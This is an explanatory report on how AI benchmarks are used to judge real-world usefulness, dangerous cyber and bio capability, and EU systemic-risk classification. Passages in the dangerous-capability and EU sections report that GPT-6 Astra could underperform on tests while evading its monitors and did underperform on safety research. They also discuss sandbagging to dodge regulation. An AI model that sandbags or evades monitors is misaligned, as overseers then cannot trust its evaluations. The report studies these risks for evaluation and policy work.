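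METR's own 80% horizons have a related weakness. One of the measure's main creators explained in January (METR, 2026) that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so improving on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

Naam is right that nobody should read a 40-hour horizon as permission to delegate a week's work. METR also says in its note that a horizon of X hours does not mean that people can hand over all tasks shorter than X. But a good part of the 33-fold gap probably comes from the two sides counting different people's hours and from tasks that no one could have finished, so the gap doesn't mean that the models are 33 times worse than their scores suggest.

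### Trials with experienced developers

Records of delegated tasks show what agents finish, but not whether the people who use them save time. In early 2025 Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR measured this in a randomised trial. Sixteen developers listed 246 jobs they needed to do on large open-source projects, where they had worked for five years on average. For each job, the researchers chose at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved about 62% of SWE-bench Verified, one of the best results at the time.

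The developers took 19% longer to finish jobs with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Surveys about how much AI helps, including OpenAI's question about staff, are therefore weak evidence. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent a good deal of time reading and correcting code they then threw away.

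The trial shows that a high benchmark score didn't guarantee that the tools would save time, but the participants had unusually little to gain from them because they knew their projects extremely well and held the code to high standards. The tools were also far weaker than today's.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI (95% interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took about 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thought the true benefit was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason.

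Those missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most. METR's sample is therefore biased in the opposite direction from OpenAI's, which contains only the tasks researchers chose to give to an agent. A randomised trial needs people willing to work without the tool, and they become harder to find as the tool improves. METR (2026) has since turned to other evidence, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

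### Would a maintainer accept the code?

SWE-bench counts a fix as correct if it passes the project's tests, but in a real project maintainers also decide whether to accept it. In March 2026 Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and colleagues at METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes by AI agents.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also showed them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' approval rates by this figure, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%.

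Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests. On average, the agents scored about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than on the tests. The reasons for rejection included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to solve the problem.

The result shows that a SWE-bench score overstates how much of the code a project could use straight away, but METR doesn't regard it as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better prompts might also have helped, since nobody had told the agents about each project's standards. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figures don't describe current models.

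An earlier METR check, from 2025, found an even larger gap on 18 tasks from the developers' own projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of its work was ready to merge. The usual problems were missing tests, thin documentation and untidy code. These are easy to miss in a benchmark because a program with all three can still give the right output.

### Why scores run ahead of real work

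According to METR's January note, benchmarks may overestimate real performance because they favour tasks that a program can grade. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on tasks of this kind, so any task that suits a benchmark would also suit training. Models can therefore be better at gradable work than at other work, even if no test item has leaked. To avoid the overestimate, a test writer would have to build more realistic tasks than AI companies use in training, which is hard.

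The difference between 79% and 25% in OpenAI's data may arise partly because a failed training run often gives clear signs, while good serving code has to meet several demands at once. People interviewed for the study also criticised the agents' research judgement, which fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that call for judgement.

Missing context is another cause of the gap between scores and real work. A benchmark task has to be self-contained, or the comparison between models wouldn't be fair. At work, people rely on things that nobody has written down, such as which customer complained last time or why a strange line of code must stay. METR's suite had no tasks in which a model exchanges several messages with a person, so its results don't show whether a model with a very long horizon could replace an employee who talks to a manager every week. System builders can narrow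 the gap without waiting for a better model by supplying some of this context through documents, instructions and access to past decisions.

Results also carry over poorly from one field to another. METR found that horizons were similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. Even within software, longer tasks aren't always harder for models. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't correlate with a model's success. In its note, METR says it still doesn't know why.

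Most scores don't account for how serious a mistake is or how long it takes to find. In its note, METR says some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate above 98%, because errors are serious and hard to spot. Current benchmarks can't measure reliability at that level. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need about 300 very varied tasks for each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

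Better models may not reduce the time people spend checking their work. A model with twice the time horizon might need help half as often, but METR expects its remaining failures to be more complex, so each one would take a person longer to resolve.

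## From scores to judgements of dangerous capability

Developers use benchmark scores to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or shut down a hospital's computers. A misleading score could do much more harm here than when a company is choosing a coding model, where it wastes some time and money. The largest developers have therefore published safety frameworks that set out in advance which abilities would call for stronger safeguards.

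### The chain from a harm to a safeguard

A framework starts from a harm scenario, such as an attacker using a model to break into well-protected computers that many people depend on. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the scenario becomes realistic. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

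Nobody can directly test whether a model could carry out cyberattacks on banks and power stations, because that would mean attacking real ones. Developers use proxies, such as benchmarks of known software flaws, simulated company networks, and sessions in which security experts work with the model. People then judge whether the results show that the model has reached the threshold for dangerous capability. If it has, the developer must put the matching safeguards in place before going further.

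The frameworks differ in how much they rely on test results. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a High and a Critical threshold for each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework gives no details of the tests and leaves the response to a Critical result to be decided later. No benchmark could directly measure some of the thresholds. For example, a model reaches the High threshold for self-improvement if it helps OpenAI as much as giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant would.

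Google's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds critical capability levels, and Google sets a lower alert threshold on its tests. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google examines it more closely before deciding whether it has reached the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for hacking in 2025, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

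Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to tie each threshold to a set of safeguards, which the company applied if it couldn't show that a model was below the threshold. With version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic moved to Risk Reports, in which it makes a case for how much risk its models pose overall. Test results are only part of the evidence in these reports, so a single faulty benchmark has less effect on the conclusion, but outsiders find it harder to check whether the company has followed its own rules.

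### Ruling danger out

A test that is easier than a dangerous task can rule out a model's ability to do that task. If a model can't solve beginners' hacking exercises, it can't break into a bank's network by itself. But a model that solves all the exercises might still fail to break into the network.

Some invented numbers show how large this asymmetry can be. Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, that a dangerous model would pass a certain test 95% of the time, and that a harmless one would pass it half the time. If the model fails, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives

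chance that it is dangerous = (0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 1.1%

If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous rises only from 10% to about 17%. A failure is reassuring because a dangerous model would hardly ever fail. But if poor elicitation made dangerous models fail 40% of the time, a failure would lower the chance only to 8%.

Deliberate underperformance would have the same effect. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade its monitors. This doesn't show that the model habitually does so, but low scores from a model with this ability are weaker evidence of safety.

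Saturation removes the reassurance altogether, because hardly any model fails and harmless models pass as often as dangerous ones, so a pass leaves the chance of danger at 10%. A test can lose most of its power to rule out danger long before it saturates. In CyScenarioBench, a benchmark from the security company Irregular, a model has to complete a simulated attack from start to finish. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists scores of 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 36.7% for Claude Mythos 5. GPT-6 Astra then scored 59%, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Gemini 3 Pro's score was good evidence that it couldn't carry out such attacks unaided, but GPT-6 Astra's score supports no such claim, even though it is far from the ceiling.

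### What replaced the saturated tests

A system card is the report on tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so they could no longer help rule out that the model had reached the next capability threshold. The company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools.

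METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's Risk Report from the same month did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the report's staff survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. An earlier METR trial with experienced developers had also shown that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been right, but the survey was not an adequate substitute for the tests it had replaced.

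OpenAI had the same problem with ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but some of the flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new set of 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Security experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks.

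This evidence is much better than a staff survey because it comes close to what the Critical threshold describes, but it costs more and outsiders can't easily repeat it. A few such successes are enough to show that a model is dangerous, while showing that it isn't would require many failures by experts who had tried hard.

### How large a step was Claude Mythos Preview?

In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure their software under Project Glasswing. Sceptics thought the company was exaggerating, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores on various hacking benchmarks. Epoch AI's June review of the public evidence shows how benchmark saturation can hide a real difference between models.

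The researchers combined about fifteen benchmarks into one hacking index, using a modified version of their general capabilities index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The two models had looked alike because several of the first benchmarks used to compare them were nearly saturated, and because some of the scores came from an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

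The index adjusts for faulty items. ExploitGym has 898 real flaws, but its creators estimated that only 60% to 70% of them allow the kind of attack that counts as a success, so Epoch treated 65% as a perfect score. Epoch reports that any ceiling of 50% or more would have given similar results.

The index mostly measures how well models exploit flaws that testers describe to them. An attacker must first find a flaw, and no unsaturated public benchmark measured that ability. Epoch instead looked at reports of serious flaws from 21 organisations, which were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase may be due as much to money as to the model, because Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The result for curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, supports this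 explanation. Its maintainers had already searched for flaws with several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one more, of low severity.

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This distinction is more useful than a single verdict on whether the model was dangerous, because a defender with a list of suspected flaws should worry about how quickly attackers can now exploit them, even if the list grows no faster.

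### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra before it had concluded whether the model had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. On 7 August 2026, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that early test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out that level. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began to monitor all agentic use of the model. On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached the threshold, and two days later it released the model, with the most advanced hacking abilities open only to a small group of testers.

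Acting before the evidence was complete makes sense because a false alarm would have delayed OpenAI by a few weeks, while a missed danger could have harmed a great many people outside the company.

Irregular's results support the finding of a large gain but are less clear about the threshold. The success rates below are from FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of attacks on real software and hardware.

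| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model solved an Elite challenge, which is some evidence against the broadest reading of "Critical". But the labels are a poor guide to how difficult the challenges are for the models, since both did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones. The threshold also doesn't specify a number, so OpenAI had to decide whether its own experts' successes covered "many" systems, and another company could have decided otherwise from the same results.

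### The UK institute's simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that security experts build for practice attacks. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the range, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

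These results were weak evidence about well-protected companies. The designers of the range had deliberately left a way in, and AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI then spent five months on a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls and no planted route for an attacker.

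| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The figures come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models worked without human help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

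Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of 76% or more, by the Wilson interval. That range accounts only for chance variation on one network, under conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what members of the public could get the models to do. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than the designers had intended. No defenders were watching the network, whereas staff at a well-run company would have a good chance of noticing an intruder during a 15-hour attack. However, at $168 per attempt, an attacker could afford to target many companies.

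AISI said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. The results are mainly relevant to the second condition, which is an attack on a well-protected target from start to finish with only a general goal, and they provide outside evidence for it that OpenAI's own tests couldn't. They provide much less evidence about the first condition, which concerns many critical systems in the real world. The extra starting access matters more here than the missing safeguards, because the threshold is about what the model can do, and testers have to switch the safeguards off to measure that.

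AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the Zero Energy range "to hold for a lot longer". The range can still show that a weaker model lacks the ability it tests, but OpenAI's best models saturated it on first use, so it can distinguish between them only by time and cost.

### Turning scores into probabilities

A threshold divides models into those that need more safeguards and those that don't, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect. Some researchers want to estimate that directly, as engineers do for nuclear power stations. The basic calculation is

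expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Take an invented example of one type of attack on small businesses.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Expected harm a year | $20 million | $60 million |

The model adds $40 million a year. No single factor as much as doubles, but together they triple the harm.

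It is hard to get from a benchmark score to a judgement of dangerous capability. Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French organisation that studies AI risk, tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They showed experts what a model could do on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and asked how likely an attacker with such a model would be to succeed at a step in an attack. The researchers called this a pilot study and found the method promising.

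In later work, SaferAI's researchers modelled nine different cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and estimated how AI would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Following the Delphi method, experts gave estimates, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. Language models simulating experts gave further estimates. A computer then drew values from the estimated ranges thousands of times to produce a range for the total harm.

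A high benchmark score may matter less than it seems to if the benchmark covers only one step of an attack. If an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. A model that raises one step to 90% raises the total only to about 11%, because the attacker still has to complete the other three. A benchmark that tests only the improved step would make the increase in risk look much larger.

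Supporters of these models argue that people who decide on safeguards already make such estimates in their heads, and that writing them down as numbers lets others see and correct them. The calculation can also show which safeguard would help most. If most of the extra harm comes from a larger number of attackers, checking users' identities may reduce harm more than making the AI model slightly worse at one task.

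The main objection is that the experts have little data to learn from. Suppose the 90% range for each factor in the right-hand column of the table runs from half the stated value to double it. If the errors are independent, the range for the expected harm runs from about $18 million to $199 million. The bottom of that range is below the $20 million expected without the model, so the calculation doesn't establish that the model increases the harm. Errors the experts share would widen the range, and language models that imitate experts probably share many errors. Attackers and defenders also change their behaviour once a model is available.

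According to Epoch, Mythos Preview has essentially saturated Cybench, so an estimate based on Cybench alone would be nearly the same for that model and for any stronger one. The dollar estimates are useful for comparing safeguards and for finding the assumption that matters most, but they are much too uncertain for a difference of a few million dollars to decide whether a model passes or fails.

### Measuring how much a model helps people

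Researchers can replace some of the guesswork with an uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with a model and another without. Anthropic ran such a trial for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The company judged that it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, and applied stronger safeguards.

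A good written plan is still only a proxy for success in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Earlier that year, OpenAI's o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test of practical laboratory problems. High scores on such a test evidently didn't mean that the models could make novices competent in the laboratory.

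The models in this trial may still have helped. The two percentages correspond to about four people and five, so few that even a doubling would have been hard to detect. Participants with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers' best estimate was that the models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Trials like this take months to run and analyse, so their results nearly always describe models that developers have already replaced. Such trials also can't safely include the most dangerous tasks.

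### Outside assessors with inside access

Some dangers arise inside a company, before any customer can use the model. If AI greatly speeds up a company's research, for example, the evidence is in internal records. METR (2025) therefore planned to regularly assess each company as a whole, using both its own tests and information requested from the company.

METR's review of Anthropic's Risk Report shows why such access matters. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence that the public couldn't see, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and the staff survey. A reader of the Risk Report alone would have had to take Anthropic's summary of this evidence on trust. METR had seen some of it through other work with the company, and tried to mark where that evidence influenced its conclusions.

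METR has since published an independent assessment of how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. The faster rise in Anthropic's index scores that METR reported in November isn't enough alone to answer that question, because more computing power and staff could have the same effect. Records of how researchers spend their time and computing budget could help, but an outside assessor can examine them only if the company agrees.

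## Benchmarks in the EU's classification of general-purpose models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks and reduce those risks. Other developers have lighter duties, mostly to provide documentation. The Act allows benchmarks to be used to decide which models fall into the stricter category, but so far the main criterion has been the amount of computing used in training.

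### What the law requires

The Act calls the stricter category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models. Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, as of 27 July 2026, a model belongs in the category if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools "including indicators and benchmarks". The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent.

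High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act names no benchmark for judging this and sets no score. It does set a figure for computing. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. A common estimate is

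training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

A model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, therefore reaches the limit after about 17 trillion tokens.

A developer can work out this figure before training ends, and a model can't lower it by answering badly. But the figure doesn't account for better data or more efficient methods, so a newer model can be more capable than an older one that took more computing to train. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory notes, therefore describes computing as only one approximation of capability, which benchmarks should supplement. It adds that those benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk.

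When the Commission considers adding a model by its own decision, it must weigh criteria that include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing used, and benchmarks and evaluations of capability, according to Better Regulation's *Annex XIII*. The Act gives none of these criteria a fixed weight. This route matters for models that are not among the most advanced. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that such models may still pose systemic risks because of their reach or the scaffolds built around them.

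Developers can also argue that a model which meets the criteria poses no systemic risk, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. Low benchmark scores would be obvious evidence to cite, but they are weak evidence of inability unless the testers tried hard to get higher ones.

Once a model is classified as having systemic risk, Article 55 requires its developer to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*). This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous.

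### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't specify what makes an evaluation good. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing it is voluntary. Under Article 55, developers that neither follow an approved code nor comply with a European standard must show the Commission that they have another adequate way to meet their obligations.

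Developers that sign the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commit to evaluating their models throughout the models' life, using at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. The chapter also has specific rules on elicitation, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises. Testers must minimise the chance that a model scores below its real ability because of a poor set-up or deception by the model. Their efforts must also match what people who might misuse the model could do, such as adapting the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing budget, or training the model further. A developer that ran a default set-up once and reported a low score would not meet this standard.

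Outside evaluators must also test the model. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer is exempt only if it can't find a qualified evaluator or can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Similarity depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. Saturation makes this comparison less reliable, because two models that both score 98% on an easy test may differ greatly on harder and more dangerous tasks.

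### A proposed formula for classification

The Code's safety rules apply to models that are already in the stricter category. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) describes a method for deciding which models belong there. The three wrote it as outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and it is not Commission policy.

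They suggest a suite of six benchmarks. Four are MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The other two are small versions of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, in which models act as software and machine-learning engineers. The researchers demonstrated the method by running the first four on 33 models. With M, G, L and H for a model's results on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, level 5 of MATH and HumanEval, each as a number from 0 to 1, principal component analysis gave this formula:

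score = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the sample a score of about 0. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight mainly because models' scores varied least on it, so each percentage point counts for more. After adjusting for this, the four benchmarks have nearly equal weights, between 23% and 26%.

The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. They thought OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic choices by July 2025. They also describe a simpler version that averages the benchmark scores, and expect it to lose very little accuracy.

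To save money, the researchers suggest testing in stages. Their thresholds are again illustrative. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests, because the regulator assumes it lacks high-impact capabilities. The next stage requires at least 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH. Only models that pass both stages take the remaining tests, including the expensive agent tasks, and receive an overall score.

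All models answer under the same conditions, without worked examples and with room to reason step by step. Developers run MMLU-Pro once and average three runs on each of the other three question sets. For the agent tasks, the researchers propose a plain scaffold with a command line, Python and an editing tool. They accept that this scaffold won't show a model's best performance, because classification needs only the differences between models. The Code's elicitation rules, by contrast, aim to bring out a model's best performance. A model could therefore score below the classification threshold in the plain scaffold and never get the more thorough tests that would show what it can do in a better one.

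### A model close to the threshold

Suppose a new model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 45% on GPQA Diamond, 60% on the MATH problems and 88% on HumanEval. It passes both preliminary stages, and its overall score on the four-benchmark formula is

1.82 + 1.47 + 1.38 + 1.74 − 5.25 = 1.16

This is above the threshold of 0.99, but each of the four results contains chance error. Multiplying each benchmark's standard error, calculated with the usual formula, by its weight gives the following contributions.

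| Benchmark | Items | Model's score | Standard error | Weighted standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 70% | 0.4 points | 0.011 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 45% | 3.5 points | 0.116 |
| MATH level 5 | 1,324 | 60% | 1.3 points | 0.031 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 88% | 2.5 points | 0.050 |

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the overall score is the square root of the sum of the squares in the last column, or about 0.13. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 0.91 to 1.42, which includes the threshold. A model whose true score was 0.99 would score 1.16 or more about 9% of the time.

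GPQA Diamond causes almost four fifths of the variance, because it combines few questions with the largest weight. On a single run, eleven more wrong answers on its 198 questions would move the model below the threshold. If two thirds of the variance on each test comes from differences between runs, averaging three runs lowers the overall standard error to about 0.10, but the interval still just includes 0.99. Adding questions like GPQA's would reduce the error more than adding further runs.

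GPT-4o's own score is also uncertain. If the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5 on each test, the standard error of the difference between their scores is again about 0.13. Even rounding matters at this scale. The published formula uses weights rounded to two decimal places and gives GPT-4o a score of 0.98, just below its own threshold.

Besides GPT-4o, four of the 33 models scored within two standard errors (0.26) of the threshold. A regulator could treat the classification of such models as undecided and test them further. If it went by the score alone, chance would decide some cases, either imposing large costs on a developer or possibly leaving a gap in safety.

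Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the ranking is and consider it robust enough for practical purposes. When they left out one benchmark at a time, the new rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.93 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. At 0.91, about 23 of the 528 pairs of models swap order. This suggests that the ranking as a whole is stable, but it is weaker evidence that classification is, because classification depends only on the models near the threshold. The sample also ranges from Llama 2 to o3-mini, and models that differ so much are easy to rank.

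The data contain obvious faults, which the researchers acknowledge. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best models of early 2025, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama-2-7B, a small and much older model, has a score of 73.3% on the hardest MATH problems, slightly higher than o1-preview's. The researchers present their results as a proof of concept, and a regulator would have to recalculate the weights from clean data.

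### Old tests and a moving threshold

The proposed tests have quickly become outdated. Artificial Analysis has dropped MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond from its index, and OpenAI has abandoned SWE-bench Verified. Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought in 2025 that HumanEval might be saturated.

Saturation at the top matters because the law refers to the most advanced models. It wouldn't matter much if the threshold stayed at the level of GPT-4o, which got fewer than half of the GPQA questions right. A model with 92% on MMLU-Pro, 94% on GPQA Diamond, 98% on the MATH problems and 97% on HumanEval would score 4.39, while a perfect model would score 4.90. That leaves half a point for all further progress, compared with a gap of about two points between GPT-4o and o3-mini in the study. Errors in the answer keys would take up part of that half point.

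The study proposes reviewing the benchmarks, threshold and test procedures every six months, with help from an expert group. Regular review is sensible, but the proposed rule for retiring tests is too weak. A benchmark counts as saturated when the top three models are within one percentage point of the ceiling. In August 2026 the best scores were 94.1% on GPQA Diamond and 91.6% on MMLU-Pro. Neither test would have counted as saturated unless the regulator had lowered the ceiling to allow for faulty questions, which the proposal permits.

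Replacing the tests is also hard. As a rough guide, the researchers consider a benchmark too expensive if a run costs more than $1,000 or if setup takes a skilled person more than three days. Running Claude Opus 4.8 on ARC-AGI-3 cost more than $10,000. The researchers suggest using a subset of an expensive benchmark's tasks, such as 50 from SWE-bench Verified, but a score of 50% on 50 tasks has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

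A threshold that rises with the best models creates a different problem, because a model can leave the category without changing. Nine of the 33 models scored at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two of them would have remained in the category if the regulator had moved the threshold to o1-preview's score of 2.79. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept this because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

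The objection is that a model's danger doesn't depend on how it compares with other models. A model that can help a novice make a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. The Commission can cover such cases by adding individual models, but it has to decide on each one.

The fixed computing threshold has the opposite effect, because more models cross it each year. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under the rules, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A fixed figure becomes too broad if the category is meant for the leading models, as the Act's definition suggests, but a growing list is to be expected if the category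 is meant for every model above some level of danger.

### The incentive to score low

Developers usually want high scores, but a low score could keep a model out of the stricter category and spare its developer the duties in Article 55. A developer could lower the score by training the model to do badly on the chosen tests or by running them with a poor set-up.

Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that a low score would damage the developer's reputation, because customers use the same benchmarks to compare models. They argue that developers should not be allowed to train on the test items, whether to raise or lower the score, and that statistical checks or whistleblowers could expose those that did. The detailed instructions leave little room for a poor set-up on question-and-answer tests, though the researchers concede that agent tests are easier to manipulate. If the regulator gets a substantially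 better result with the methods the developer said it used, the regulator's result should count. The regulator could also keep some test items hidden.

The argument from reputation has weakened as the tests have aged, because a low score on MMLU-Pro does a developer little harm once its announcements feature other benchmarks. Instructions and independent checks are stronger safeguards. Checks matter even when nobody intends to mislead, since an accidental fault in the set-up moved DeepSeek-R1, a leading model, almost to the bottom of the table.

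Staged testing also makes manipulation easier. A model that scores 64% on MMLU-Pro would leave the process at the first stage, even if it could score 60% on GPQA Diamond, 90% on the MATH problems and 95% on HumanEval. Its overall score would be 2.33, higher than all but three of the 33 models. A developer would therefore need to lower only one result. Since all four question sets are cheap to run, the regulator could require all of them and use staging only for agent tasks.

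None of these measures fully deals with a model that underperforms without its developer's knowledge, as GPT-6 Astra did on safety research. Hidden test items don't help if the model recognises the kind of test, and the model might score just as low when the regulator runs the test itself.

### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

A general capability score can also miss a model that is mediocre overall but dangerous in one respect. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a companion study for the research centre, proposes poor results on safety benchmarks as a second reason to classify a model as a systemic risk. Such benchmarks test whether a model gives harmful help or behaves in harmful ways, for example by deceiving people.

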